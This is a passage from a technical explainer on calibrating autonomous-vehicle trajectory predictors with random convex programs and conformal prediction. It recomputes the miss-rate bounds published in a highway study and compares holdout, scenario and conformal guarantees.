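The corresponding random convex program maximises c₁ + … + c₁₇, subject to the constraint that, in each calibration case, the threshold for the driver's base trajectory does not exceed the network's score for that trajectory. (The study prints "min" in place of "max", but minimising the sum would make the thresholds as low as possible.) Each case constrains only one threshold, so the program separates into 17 problems, each solved by taking a minimum. This takes one pass through the data and no optimisation software.

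The support constraints are the lowest-scoring cases, at most one for each base trajectory. A single unusual case can therefore determine how the predictor treats a manoeuvre. Suppose 200 calibration drivers changed lanes to the left, and the network scored the manoeuvre above 0.6 for 199 of them. The other driver squeezed into a gap, and the network gave that lane change a score of only 0.02. The threshold becomes 0.02, so the predictor treats a left lane change as possible in almost every scene. A tracking error that shifts a car sideways could have the same effect.

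The guarantee still holds when this happens. If all 17 thresholds fell to zero, the predictor would accept every base trajectory in every scene and never miss, but the planner would have to avoid all 17 for every nearby vehicle. The size of the prediction sets therefore matters as much as the miss rate. Chen and colleagues do not report how many base trajectories their calibrated predictor accepted in a typical scene, so we can't tell from their results how much freedom the bound leaves the planner.

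A base trajectory with no calibration cases has the opposite problem. No case limits its threshold, so the program raises it to the maximum of 1 and the predictor never accepts the manoeuvre. Each new driver who performs it counts as a miss. The theorem accounts for these misses, because a manoeuvre absent from thousands of cases is probably rare. An engineer may still prefer to set the threshold to zero, which can only reduce the miss rate.

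Rare manoeuvres are less well protected than common ones. If a manoeuvre has n calibration cases, a new case of it has an average chance of 1/(n + 1) of being a miss, by the same ranking argument as in the earlier example with 99 cases. That chance is about 5% for a manoeuvre with 20 calibration cases and 0.01% for one with 10,000.

### The published bounds

Chen and colleagues calibrated their predictor on seven sets of different sizes and measured the miss rate on separate data. Their bounds on the miss rate, all labelled as holding with 99% confidence, fall from 0.19% with 15,946 calibration cases to 0.039% with 63,786. The measured miss rates fall from 0.093% to 0.016%.

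Their theorem gives the bound as Φ(ε, M + 1, N), where M is the number of base trajectories. Recomputing ε from it with M = 17 reproduces the published bound at 99% confidence only in the first row. The study does not include the two recomputed columns below.

| Calibration cases | Published bound | Recomputed, 99% confidence | Recomputed, 90% confidence | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
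| 15,946 | 0.19% | 0.192% | 0.155% | 0.093% |
| 23,919 | 0.103% | 0.128% | 0.103% | 0.05% |
| 31,893 | 0.077% | 0.096% | 0.078% | 0.05% |
| 39,866 | 0.062% | 0.077% | 0.062% | 0.035% |
| 47,839 | 0.052% | 0.064% | 0.052% | 0.032% |
| 55,813 | 0.044% | 0.055% | 0.044% | 0.014% |
| 63,786 | 0.039% | 0.048% | 0.039% | 0.016% |

The other six rows match 90% confidence, to within 0.001 percentage points. Multiplying each bound by its number of cases gives a quick check. For small ε, the formula makes this product nearly constant, about 30.6 at 99% confidence and 24.8 at 90%. The published bounds give 30.3 in the first row and between 24.6 and 24.9 in the rest. A different count of support constraints would not explain the change, because the products in those six rows fall between the 99% confidence values for 14 support constraints (24.1) and 15 (25.4). The study most likely computed six of its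 bounds at 90% confidence and mislabelled them.

A separate error makes the bound too high. Calafiore's theorem uses ζ − 1, and a program with 17 thresholds that always has a solution has ζ ≤ 17, so the correct expression is Φ(ε, 16, N). The study uses ζ = 18, as if the program might have no solution, and then does not subtract one. With the correct expression, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.176% for the smallest calibration set and 0.044% for the largest. The two errors partly cancel, so the published 0.039% is only slightly too low.

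All the measured miss rates are below even the 90% bounds, as expected. The ranking argument for rare manoeuvres also bounds the average miss rate. Each base trajectory contributes at most 1/(N + 1), however common it is, so the average over calibration sets is at most 17/(N + 1). This bound is 0.107% for the smallest set and 0.027% for the largest.

The measured rates are below this average in all seven rows. This may be partly due to chance, and the rows are probably not independent. The seven set sizes are almost exactly 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of about 79,700 cases, which suggests that Chen and colleagues drew the sets from one pool. If the test data also share vehicles with the calibration data, the measured rates may be lower than the rates for new drivers.

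The bounds also assume that the segments are independent, although they come from only 6,101 vehicles. Calibrating on one segment from each of 3,000 vehicles would give a 99% bound of about 0.93%, more than 20 times the published 0.039%.

### Retraining the last layer

Post-bloating changes only 17 numbers. Chen and colleagues also tried adjusting more of the network with a *support vector machine* (SVM). An SVM is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary (a hyperplane). It performed poorly when applied directly to the 21 scene features, because it lacked good nonlinear features. They therefore trained the network as before, removed its output layer and used the n values from the last hidden layer as features. The calibration cases then determine a new boundary in this n-dimensional space, whose "possible" side contains every manoeuvre that a driver performed.

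The original output layer already defines a hyperplane for each base trajectory in the same space as the SVM. Lowering a threshold shifts that hyperplane without rotating it. The SVM can also rotate it, which might exclude more false alarms while still containing all the calibration cases.

Fitting with this extra freedom takes more data. A hyperplane in n dimensions has n + 1 adjustable numbers, so Chen and colleagues give Helly's dimension as n + 1. With 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, for example, one hyperplane could have 65 support constraints and would need about 8,500 calibration cases for a 1% bound at 99% confidence. One program fitting separate hyperplanes for all 17 base trajectories could have 1,105 support constraints and would need about 118,000 cases. Chen and colleagues found that the SVM performed about as well as post-bloating, which was much easier to implement and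 had a smaller Helly's dimension. They therefore reported only post-bloating results in the main part of their study.

The SVM procedure comes from *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2020), which used it to bound how hard a following driver might accelerate during a lane change. Recorded driving supplied the positive examples. The negative examples came from a program that searched for accelerations that would prevent the controlled car from changing lanes safely. With several hyperplanes, Chen and colleagues could prove only a much weaker guarantee, which relies on Markov's inequality. Under that inequality, a bound with 99% confidence has to be 100 times the bound on the average miss rate.

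The procedure also needs a correction, because Calafiore's theorem assumes a fixed objective, with the random cases entering only as constraints. The SVM's objective includes a term for each positive case, which pulls the boundary towards the data. Removing any one of these cases may therefore move the boundary, and the number of influential cases may be as large as N. An engineer can avoid this by computing the objective from training data and using the calibration cases only as constraints.

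The convex theory would not cover adjusting the whole network in this way, because the scores are not convex in the hidden-layer weights. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, explain that every case may be a support constraint in a non-convex problem. If so, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

Geng and colleagues also describe a newer theorem for non-convex problems. The engineer solves the problem, then finds a subset of k cases that would have given the same solution. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most

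1 − [β / (N·C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k)).

For N = 63,786, k = 17 and β = 1%, this gives 0.27%, about six times the convex bound of 0.044%. For a retrained network, k would probably be much larger than 17.

### Discarding outlying cases

Post-bloating has to include even the strangest calibration case. Calafiore's theory lets the engineer discard r cases and solve the program with the rest, provided that the final solution violates every discarded constraint. The bound becomes

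P(V(D) > ε) ≤ C(r + ζ − 1, r) · Φ(ε, r + ζ − 1, N).

Both changes weaken the bound. The binomial tail allows for r more cases, and the factor in front accounts for choosing which cases to discard after seeing the data.

Almost any rule for choosing which cases to discard will work, as long as it does not depend on their order. Calafiore describes a greedy method, which repeatedly removes the constraint whose removal improves the objective value most. This is very simple for post-bloating, because only the 17 lowest-scoring cases can affect the thresholds. The software finds the one whose removal would raise its threshold most, discards it and repeats. In the lane-change example, it would discard the driver who squeezed into the gap, and the threshold would rise from 0.02 to above 0.6.

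With one threshold, the factor in front equals 1 and discarding requires few additional cases. For a 1% bound with 99% confidence, the requirement rises from 459 cases to 662 when one is discarded and to about 2,010 when ten are. With 17 thresholds, discarding ten cases raises the requirement from about 2,800 to 6,940. The factor is then C(26, 10), or about 5.3 million, and accounts for roughly 2,900 of the additional cases. With the highway study's largest calibration set, discarding ten cases would raise the bound from 0.044% to 0.109%.

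The number of extra cases needed per discarded case falls as r grows. For ζ = 5, ε = 1% and a failure probability of one in a billion, Calafiore lists required sample sizes of 3,134 with no cases discarded, 5,980 with ten and 21,060 with 100. Those 100 cases make up 0.47% of the sample, about half the miss rate that the bound allows.

The factor may make the bound looser than necessary. According to *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020), the bound is exact for some programs when no constraints are discarded, but it is hard to devise a removal rule that gives a tight bound when some are.

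The engineer should fix r before looking at the scores. Choosing r after seeing how much each removal helps uses the calibration data again, and the formula does not account for this. Removing cases by hand because they look like tracking errors has the same problem. The engineer can use a filter fixed in advance, such as one that rejects any car with an impossible acceleration, but the guarantee then covers only cases that pass the filter.

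### Reducing the number of support constraints

A smaller Helly's dimension gives a tighter bound from the same data. The dimension is often hard to calculate, but *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that upper bounds on it are usually much easier to find. The number of variables is one upper bound, and the program's structure may give a smaller one.

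Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2015) show in *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence* that if the random quantity enters the constraints only as an amount added to each of r fixed functions of x, there are at most r support constraints, however many variables x contains. One of their examples has n variables and a single constraint of this type. The largest sampled amount alone determines the solution, so Helly's dimension is 1, although the usual bound is n.

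This rule again gives 17 support constraints for the 17 separate thresholds. An engineer can reduce that number by redesigning the calibration. Suppose the training data provide a provisional threshold for each base trajectory, and calibration lowers all 17 by the same amount t until they admit every calibration case. Only t varies, so there is one support constraint, and 459 cases are enough for the 1% bound. With 63,786 cases, the bound at 99% confidence would be 0.007%, compared with 0.044% for separate thresholds.

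However, one odd case now lowers every threshold. A driver who squeezes into a small gap makes the predictor more permissive about braking and drifting as well. An intermediate choice is to sort the base trajectories into groups and use one shift for each group. Five groups need 1,157 cases for the same 1% bound. The engineer has to choose the groups and provisional thresholds using the training data; otherwise, the calibration cases would influence more than the five shifts.

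Some misses also matter more than others. A driver who unexpectedly cuts in is more dangerous than one who unexpectedly falls back. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) gives each probabilistic requirement its own count of support constraints and sample size. The count is 1 for a single threshold. The engineer could therefore limit unpredicted cut-ins to 0.1% of cases, which requires 4,603 calibration cases at 99% confidence, and unpredicted falling back to 1%, which requires 459. Each requirement has a 1% chance of failure, so both hold with at least 98% confidence.

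If more data arrive after calibration, the engineer can keep the thresholds fixed and test them on the new data. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) uses such tests to tighten the original bound, which is conservative whenever the program has fewer support constraints than Helly's dimension allows. A test also gives a bound by itself, regardless of how the thresholds were set. If 10,000 new independent cases produce no misses, the miss rate is at most 0.046% with 99% confidence.

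## Setting thresholds with conformal prediction

Post-bloating takes the lowest score recorded for each manoeuvre, and a theorem then gives the miss rate the engineer can claim. In conformal prediction, the engineer chooses a target miss rate first, and the calibration cases determine how large the prediction sets must be to meet it.

### The algorithm

The split version of conformal prediction is the usual choice for neural networks. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it for any score function s(x, y), which takes a scene x and a possible outcome y and returns a larger number when y fits the network's forecast worse.

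1. Train the network on the training set and use it to define the score.
2. Compute the score of each of the N calibration cases, with y as what the person did.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. In a new scene x, include every outcome y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose a network forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the score is the distance in metres between the forecast and the true position. Nineteen calibration cases give these scores:

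0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.97, 1.10, 1.34, 2.05

For a target of 10%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 1.34, so the prediction set is a circle of radius 1.34 metres around each new forecast. For a target of 5%, k = 19 and the radius grows to 2.05 metres.

The original form, *full* conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set. But according to Lindemann and colleagues, it requires training a new predictor for every possible outcome in every new scene, which is hardly feasible in a moving car. It also cannot provide the high-confidence guarantee that the split version provides, according to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025).

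### Why the average guarantee holds

The proof only uses ranks. The network stays fixed during calibration, so if the N calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their N + 1 scores are exchangeable too. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1. It exceeds q exactly when its rank is above k, and there are N + 1 − k such ranks. Therefore

P(miss) = (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) ≤ ε,

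because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε). Ties can only reduce misses, since the set includes outcomes that score exactly q. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so without ties the miss rate is never more than 1/(N + 1) below the target. In the pedestrian example with k = 18, it is 2/20, exactly 10%.

The formula uses N + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the N existing scores. Suppose an engineer with 20 scores and a 5% target instead uses the 95th percentile of the 20 scores, which is the 19th smallest. A new score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the target. The correct formula gives k = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold should be the largest score.

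With the 19 pedestrians, a target of 4% gives k = ⌈19.2⌉ = 20, but there is no 20th score. A new case has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring worse than all 19, so even the largest recorded score is too low a threshold. The algorithm then sets q to infinity, and the prediction set becomes the entire plane. A finite threshold requires k ≤ N, which is the same as

N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

The smallest usable calibration set therefore has 9 cases for a target of 10%, 99 for 1%, 999 for 0.1% and 2,499 for 0.04%.

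### From an average to a high-confidence guarantee

The same ranking gives the distribution of V(D), the miss rate for a fixed calibration set D. The threshold is the m-th largest score, where m = N + 1 − k. For the average guarantee, m is ε(N + 1) rounded down.

Pick any miss rate E, and let s be the score that exactly a share E of future cases exceed. V(D) is greater than E when the threshold is below s, which happens when at most m − 1 calibration scores exceed s. If the cases are independent, each exceeds s with probability E, so

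P(V(D) > E) = Φ(E, m − 1, N),

where Φ is the binomial tail used for random convex programs. This is also the upper tail of a Beta distribution with parameters m and N + 1 − m, whose mean is m/(N + 1). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that for continuous scores the high-confidence guarantee holds exactly when this probability is at most β.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of this distribution determines how often an engineer draws a bad calibration set. In the pedestrian example with a 10% target, m = 2 and the miss rate averages 10%, but it is above 10% for 42% of calibration sets and above 20% for 8%.

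To get a high-confidence guarantee, the engineer chooses the largest m for which Φ(E, m − 1, N) ≤ β. The table shows the effect for a target of 1%.

| Calibration cases | Threshold for a 1% average | Miss rate with that threshold, at 99% confidence | Threshold for 1% at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | At most 4.6% | None |
| 459 | 4th largest | At most 2.2% | Largest score |
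| 1,000 | 10th largest | At most 1.9% | 3rd largest |
| 10,000 | 100th largest | At most 1.25% | 78th largest |

With 1,000 cases, setting the threshold at the tenth largest score gives an error rate that averages 1%. Raising the threshold to the third largest score keeps the error rate at or below 1% with 99% confidence, but it enlarges the prediction set by an amount that depends on the gap between the two scores.

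*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends 1,000 calibration cases as sufficient for most purposes. That works well for a target miss rate of 10%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that the true coverage is then between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets. With a 1% target, 95% of calibration sets of this size give a miss rate between 0.48% and 1.7%, so the true rate could easily be 1.5 times the target. Matching the relative precision of the 10% case takes about 10,000 cases.

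Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler method, which is to run the ordinary algorithm but lower the target by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With 1,000 cases and 99% confidence, this lowers the target by 4.8 percentage points, so a 1% target becomes negative. To produce a finite threshold at 1%, the method needs more than 23,000 cases. A refined version needs about 2,600, and the exact binomial condition needs only 459.

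The engineer must choose the target before looking at the calibration scores. Trying 1%, finding that the sets are too large and settling for 2% breaks this rule. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, point out that an earlier study of safety verification made this kind of mistake by letting the level depend on the calibration data. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, correct for such a choice by dividing β equally among all N + 1 possible levels. With 1,000 cases and the tenth largest score as the threshold, this raises the 99% bound from 1.9% to 2.9%. A short list of targets, fixed in advance, raises the bound less because it divides β among fewer options.

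### One shared threshold or one for each class

A shared threshold can concentrate misses in a rare manoeuvre, as in the earlier example of merges. Suppose 10,000 calibration cases include 200 cut-ins, which the network tends to rate as unlikely. With a 1% target, the threshold is the 100th largest score, and 99 calibration cases have larger scores. If all 99 are cut-ins, the predictor misses about half of all cut-ins, although its overall miss rate is about 1%.

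To fix this, Vovk sorts the cases into classes and calibrates each class separately, which is also called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each class, so the average guarantee holds for each class and therefore for all cases together. In the cut-in example, the threshold for cut-ins becomes the second largest of their 200 scores, and only one score exceeds it.

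The classes can be manoeuvres, as in the highway study. This works even though nobody knows in advance which manoeuvre a driver will choose, because the software compares each candidate manoeuvre with that manoeuvre's own threshold. The classes can also be types of scene. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates separately for different driving scenarios, because errors at an intersection or a roundabout differ from those on a simple road. A guarantee by type of scene still allows the predictor to miss most cut-ins at intersections if cut-ins are rare there.

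Calibrating each class separately needs much more data. Each class must have at least 99 cases for a 1% target, so a manoeuvre that makes up 0.3% of driving requires about 33,000 calibration cases in total. To guarantee with 99% confidence that all 17 classes meet the target at once, an engineer needs at least 741 cases in each. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want to know the error in each region of an aircraft but have few simulations for some regions. With so few cases, a calibrated predictor's true coverage may be far below the average, so the paper proposes replacing the average guarantee with one for the individual predictor.

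The classes also cannot be made arbitrarily fine. Vovk proved that when measurements such as speed and distance vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee a miss rate of ε in every exact scene without assumptions about the distribution. A method with this guarantee would have to include each possible outcome with probability at least 1 − ε in almost every scene. With 17 base trajectories and ε = 1%, its prediction sets would contain at least 16.8 of them on average.

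### The highway study's results

Chen and colleagues calibrated their predictor with 23,919 trajectories and measured its miss rate on a separate set. Their score is the distance between 1 and the network's output for the base trajectory nearest to the driver's path. The threshold on this score is a range d, and the predictor accepts a base trajectory when the network's output for it is at least 1 − d. The last column below is the difference between the measured miss rate and the target.

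| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | Average range d | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1639% | 0.0972 | 0.164 |
| 1% | 1.0691% | 0.1491 | 0.069 |
| 0.5% | 0.5352% | 0.1681 | 0.035 |
| 0.3% | 0.3266% | 0.1838 | 0.027 |
| 0.2% | 0.2287% | 0.1950 | 0.029 |
| 0.1% | 0.1269% | 0.2172 | 0.027 |
| 0.04% | 0.0603% | 0.2442 | 0.020 |

The measured rate is above the target in every row. At the strictest target, it is 51% too high.

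A shortage of cases probably explains the results at that end of the table. Chen and colleagues appear to have calibrated each of the 17 base trajectories separately, since they write that the analysis can be done "per dimension of the output" and report different ranges for the trajectories. If so, a target of 0.04% requires 2,499 cases for each trajectory, or 42,483 in all. They had 23,919, so at least eight trajectories must have had too few.

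The correct range for those classes is infinite. If the software used the largest recorded score instead, a class with n cases would have an average miss rate of 1/(n + 1), which is above the target. Each such class would add at most 0.004 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Five very small classes, or a larger number of moderately small ones, would account for the excess of 0.020.

The study's post-bloating results support this explanation. Post-bloating admits every calibration case, so it is at least as permissive as any finite thresholds taken from the same scores. With 23,919 cases it still missed 0.05% of the test data, so the predictor probably could not have met a 0.04% target without always accepting some of the rare manoeuvres.

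A shortage cannot explain the excess at the 10% target, because all 17 classes together could add at most 0.07 percentage points. Chance can explain the excesses in the table, because they are close to the standard deviation of the miss rate over calibration sets, which would be about 0.19 points at the 10% target and 0.06 at 1% if the cases were independent. Dependence between segments from the same vehicle would make the standard deviation larger. Since all seven rows use the same calibration data, one unlucky draw could raise the miss rate in several of them.

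### What the ranges mean for rare manoeuvres

At the 1% target, the ranges for the 17 base trajectories vary from 0.147 to 0.995. Chen and colleagues attribute the large ranges to a lack of data. The average in the table weights each range by how common the manoeuvre is, and at 0.1491 it is barely above the smallest range. An average that low is possible only if the class with a range of 0.995 has at most 74 of the 23,919 cases. A finite range at the 1% target requires at least 99 cases, so the range for that class should have been infinite. The reported figure is probably the largest score recorded in the class.

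The predictor accepts the manoeuvre with the smallest range only when the network's output is at least 0.853, but it accepts the rare manoeuvre at an output of just 0.005. The training loss does not push an output any lower once it is below γ₂, so unless γ₂ is tiny, the predictor may accept the rare manoeuvre in almost every scene. The planner would then have to leave room for that manoeuvre around every nearby car.

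The weighted average barely reflects this drawback, because a manoeuvre that makes up 0.3% of cases has a weight of only 0.3% in the average range, even if it appears in nearly every prediction set.

An engineer with the same data could merge similar rare manoeuvres, such as several kinds of hard braking, and calibrate one threshold for them. The guarantee would then apply to the merged class. Another option is to always accept the rarest manoeuvres and check in simulation whether the planner can still change lanes.

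### Choosing the score

The average guarantee holds for any score that the engineer fixes before calibration, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in using the method. The prediction set consists of all outcomes that score at most q, so the score determines the set's shape and calibration determines only its size.

Suppose the errors in forecasting a car's position are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it. With plenty of calibration data and a 1% target, three simple scores give these sets:

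| Score | Prediction set | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the forecast | Circle of radius 7.7 m | 188 m² |
| Larger of the two errors, each divided by its standard deviation | Rectangle reaching 8.4 m along the road and 1.4 m across it in each direction | 47 m² |
| Distance after dividing each error by its standard deviation | Ellipse reaching 9.1 m along the road and 1.5 m across it in each direction | 43 m² |

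All three miss 1% of cases. But the circle reaches two lanes over on each side, so it could block an overtaking manoeuvre that the other two would allow.

Shu and colleagues measure errors along and across a route taken from the map, so their sets follow the lane around a curve. Their network gives several forecasts for each vehicle, and the score takes the smallest error in each direction, even if the two errors come from different forecasts. If one forecast has the right distance along the road and another has the right lateral position, both errors are small, although the vehicle may be outside the regions around both forecasts. Scoring each forecast by its larger error and then taking the lowest score would avoid this.

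If the score is the unscaled distance, the circle has the same radius in an empty street as in a crowded one. Dividing the distance by a predicted spread σ(x) makes the radius q·σ(x), which grows in scenes that are harder to predict. A poor estimate of σ(x) makes the sets less efficient but does not affect the guarantee, as long as the engineer fits σ(x) on training data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several ways researchers have improved coverage for particular inputs in experiments, including training the score, changing the base predictor and reweighting calibration cases.

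Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, trained a small network to set a robot's safety margin at each point on its path. The network uses 20 features, including the width of the passage and the distance to the nearest detected obstacle. Calibration on separate data then adds the same constant to every margin. In five simulated environments, the researchers compared this method with a standard version with one fixed margin. The simulations included sensors that missed glass, obstacles hidden from view and errors in the robot's position.

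The robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials with learned margins, 87.8% with the fixed margin and 77.9% with no margin. Averaged over the five environments, paths were 4.2% longer with learned margins and 10.7% longer with the fixed margin than with no margin. (The study's headline figures are 4.5% and 12.2%.) The learned margins were wider near doorways and corners and narrower in open areas. The tests involved obstacles on a map, so they do not show how well a learned score would handle people who change direction.

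Kumar and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a coverage target of 90%. On Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of place, four hand-written scores gave between 90.1% and 90.6% coverage on test images, but their average prediction set size ranged from 16.6 to 22.6 labels. The learned score reduced the average to 15.0 labels, with 89.9% coverage.

Its coverage was below 90% on all five image datasets. On CIFAR-100 it was only 88.0%, so some of the reduction in set size there may come from missing more cases. Its procedure departs from the algorithm by replacing the k-th smallest score with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores, most of them no higher than the k-th, and the rank proof does not cover this change. But the change moves the threshold by only about one rank, which would lower coverage by two percentage points only if there were fewer than 50 calibration cases. Chance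 or some other departure from the algorithm probably explains most of the gap.

Intervals based on a learned score can also miss some groups of objects more often than others. In the object-detection tests, Kumar and colleagues set a lower coverage target for large objects than for small ones, and the intervals covered 94.2% of small objects and 84.7% of large ones. In images from a car's camera, the largest objects are often the nearest road users. An engineer can keep the learned score and calibrate it separately for each size group if each group has enough cases.

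## Choosing between the methods

Random convex programs and conformal prediction are the same procedure when there is one threshold to set, so the choice between them matters only when there are several thresholds or none.

### One threshold

O'Sullivan and colleagues start from N nonconformity scores R₁, …, R_N. They drop the r largest and solve

minimise q, subject to Rᵢ ≤ q for every remaining score.

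This is a random convex program with one variable, and its solution is the largest remaining score. Conformal prediction selects the same score when r = ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the earlier example of 19 pedestrian forecasts with a 10% target, r is 1, so both methods drop the error of 2.05 metres and set the radius to 1.34 metres.

The guarantees match too. With one support constraint, the factor in front of Calafiore's discarding bound equals 1, which leaves Φ(ε, r, N), the formula from conformal prediction. The miss rate therefore follows the same Beta distribution, with an average of

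E[V(D)] = (r + 1)/(N + 1).

### From conformal prediction to d/(N + 1)

The reverse route starts with a random convex program that has d variables, discards nothing and always has exactly d support constraints. O'Sullivan and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound its average miss rate:

1. Add the new case to the N calibration cases and solve the program with all N + 1.
2. Score each case by the value of its constraint function at this solution. The d support constraints hold with equality, so they score zero. The other cases score below zero.
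3. If the new case satisfies its constraint at the old solution, adding it changes nothing. The d old support constraints still score highest, and the new case is not among them.
4. If the new case violates its constraint at the old solution, it becomes a support constraint in the larger program and is among the d highest scores.
5. All N + 1 cases are equally likely to be among the d highest, so the average miss rate is d/(N + 1).

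This is full conformal prediction, since the program includes the new case before any scores are computed. Solving the larger program is unnecessary, though, because steps 3 and 4 show that checking the new case against the old solution gives the same answer.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization: Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a shorter proof that also covers discarded cases. The proof considers running the whole procedure with the new case included. The new case can be a miss only if it is discarded in that run or is needed to determine the solution. At most r + ζ of the N + 1 cases meet either condition, so the average miss rate is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). The proof doesn't require convexity, but removing any case that meets neither condition must leave the solution unchanged.

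The greedy discarding rule for post-bloating does not meet that condition. It discards the case whose removal would raise a threshold the most, so its choice depends on the gap between the lowest and second-lowest scores for each manoeuvre. Removing a case with the second-lowest score widens that gap and may change which case the rule discards. An engineer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many cases to drop from each manoeuvre.

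Post-bloating without discards has 17 thresholds, so both arguments give 17/(N + 1), the same result as the earlier ranking argument. The average is exactly 17/(N + 1) if all 17 manoeuvres occur in the calibration data and there are no ties.

If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the miss rate between calibration sets is about √17/N, which is 0.026 percentage points for the highway study's smallest set and 0.006 percentage points for its largest. The measured miss rates are about 0.5 and 1.6 standard deviations below the calculated averages of 0.107% and 0.027%, so chance could explain either difference. The corrected bounds at 99% confidence are about 65% above these averages.

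### Testing a predictor that is already fixed

The *holdout method* suits systems with nothing left to calibrate, such as a predictor supplied with its thresholds already set, or a finished car whose failure rate the manufacturer wants to know. It tests the fixed system on N new cases and counts the misses, h. The bound is the largest miss rate e for which Φ(e, h, N), the chance of seeing h or fewer misses, is at least β. Three misses in 10,000 independent cases give a bound of 0.10% with 99% confidence.

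Dietrich and colleagues compared this method with conformal prediction and random convex programs on a simulated Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system whose motion can be chaotic. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states, which gave an area of about 19.5. They then bounded the probability that a new end state would fall outside the ellipse, requiring the bounds to hold with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹.

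With 1,500 test cases, the holdout bound averaged 0.0226 over 50 trials and the conformal bound averaged 0.0280. With 15,000 cases, the figures were 0.0073 and 0.0084. The conformal bound was looser because the number of misses in the holdout test determined which score became the threshold, so Dietrich and colleagues had to divide β by N + 1.

At more ordinary confidence levels, this correction raises the bound by a larger proportion. Both bounds for 1,500 cases correspond to about five misses, which at 99% confidence would give a holdout bound of 0.87% and a conformal bound of about 1.5%.

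A second experiment adjusted the size of the ellipse with a one-variable random convex program and, separately, with conformal prediction, setting ε to 5%. With 72,347 cases, the program discarded 3,231 scores and the two methods gave nearly identical sets. With 1,047 cases, the program discarded six scores and reduced the ellipse's area by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

The large difference with 1,047 cases comes mainly from the choice of guarantee. For an average miss rate of 5%, conformal prediction drops 51 of the 1,047 scores. The resulting set has a miss rate of at most about 10% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. Dietrich and colleagues instead aimed for 5% at that confidence when they used the random convex program. They also discarded fewer cases than they could have, because they chose the number with a simplified formula, while the exact binomial condition allows 15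 discards.

They advise using the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation to design a set and its guarantee together. They see conformal prediction as a way to refine a poor set when average coverage is enough. The advice is sensible, but they also conclude that a one-variable program needs fewer samples than conformal prediction for a high-confidence bound. That can't be true when both methods fix r in advance and aim for the same guarantee, because their miss rates then follow the same Beta distribution.

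Coppola and Mazo explain why the high-confidence form of conformal prediction is unsuitable for estimating the failure rate of a fixed system. Suppose each test run scores 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction set is then either {0}, which rules out failure, or {0, 1}, which allows both outcomes. In their example with two test runs, the set is {0} unless the system fails in both.

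Suppose half of all runs fail, and an engineer wants to show that at most 40% do. The theorem guarantees at least 60% coverage with a confidence of only 0.4², or 16%. The guarantee holds because there is a 25% chance that both test runs fail, and the set {0, 1} then covers everything. The other 75% of the time, the set is {0}, and an engineer who takes that as evidence that at most 40% of runs fail is wrong every time. The holdout method avoids this problem because it computes a bound on the failure rate from the number of failures, whatever that number is.

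### Fixing the number of discards in advance

The same equation gives the holdout bound for h misses and the conformal bound for h dropped scores, so the two are easy to confuse. A holdout test has a fixed threshold and a random number of misses, while calibration has a fixed number of dropped scores and a random threshold. Neither theorem applies if the engineer chooses both the threshold and the count after seeing the scores.

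Suppose an engineer chooses a circle of radius 2 metres and then finds that nine of 1,000 recorded errors exceed it. The holdout bound for this circle is 1.9% with 99% confidence. The engineer then notices that the tenth-largest error is only 1.7 metres and shrinks the circle to that radius. The conformal formula with r = 9 also gives 1.9%, but it does not apply, because the data determined r.

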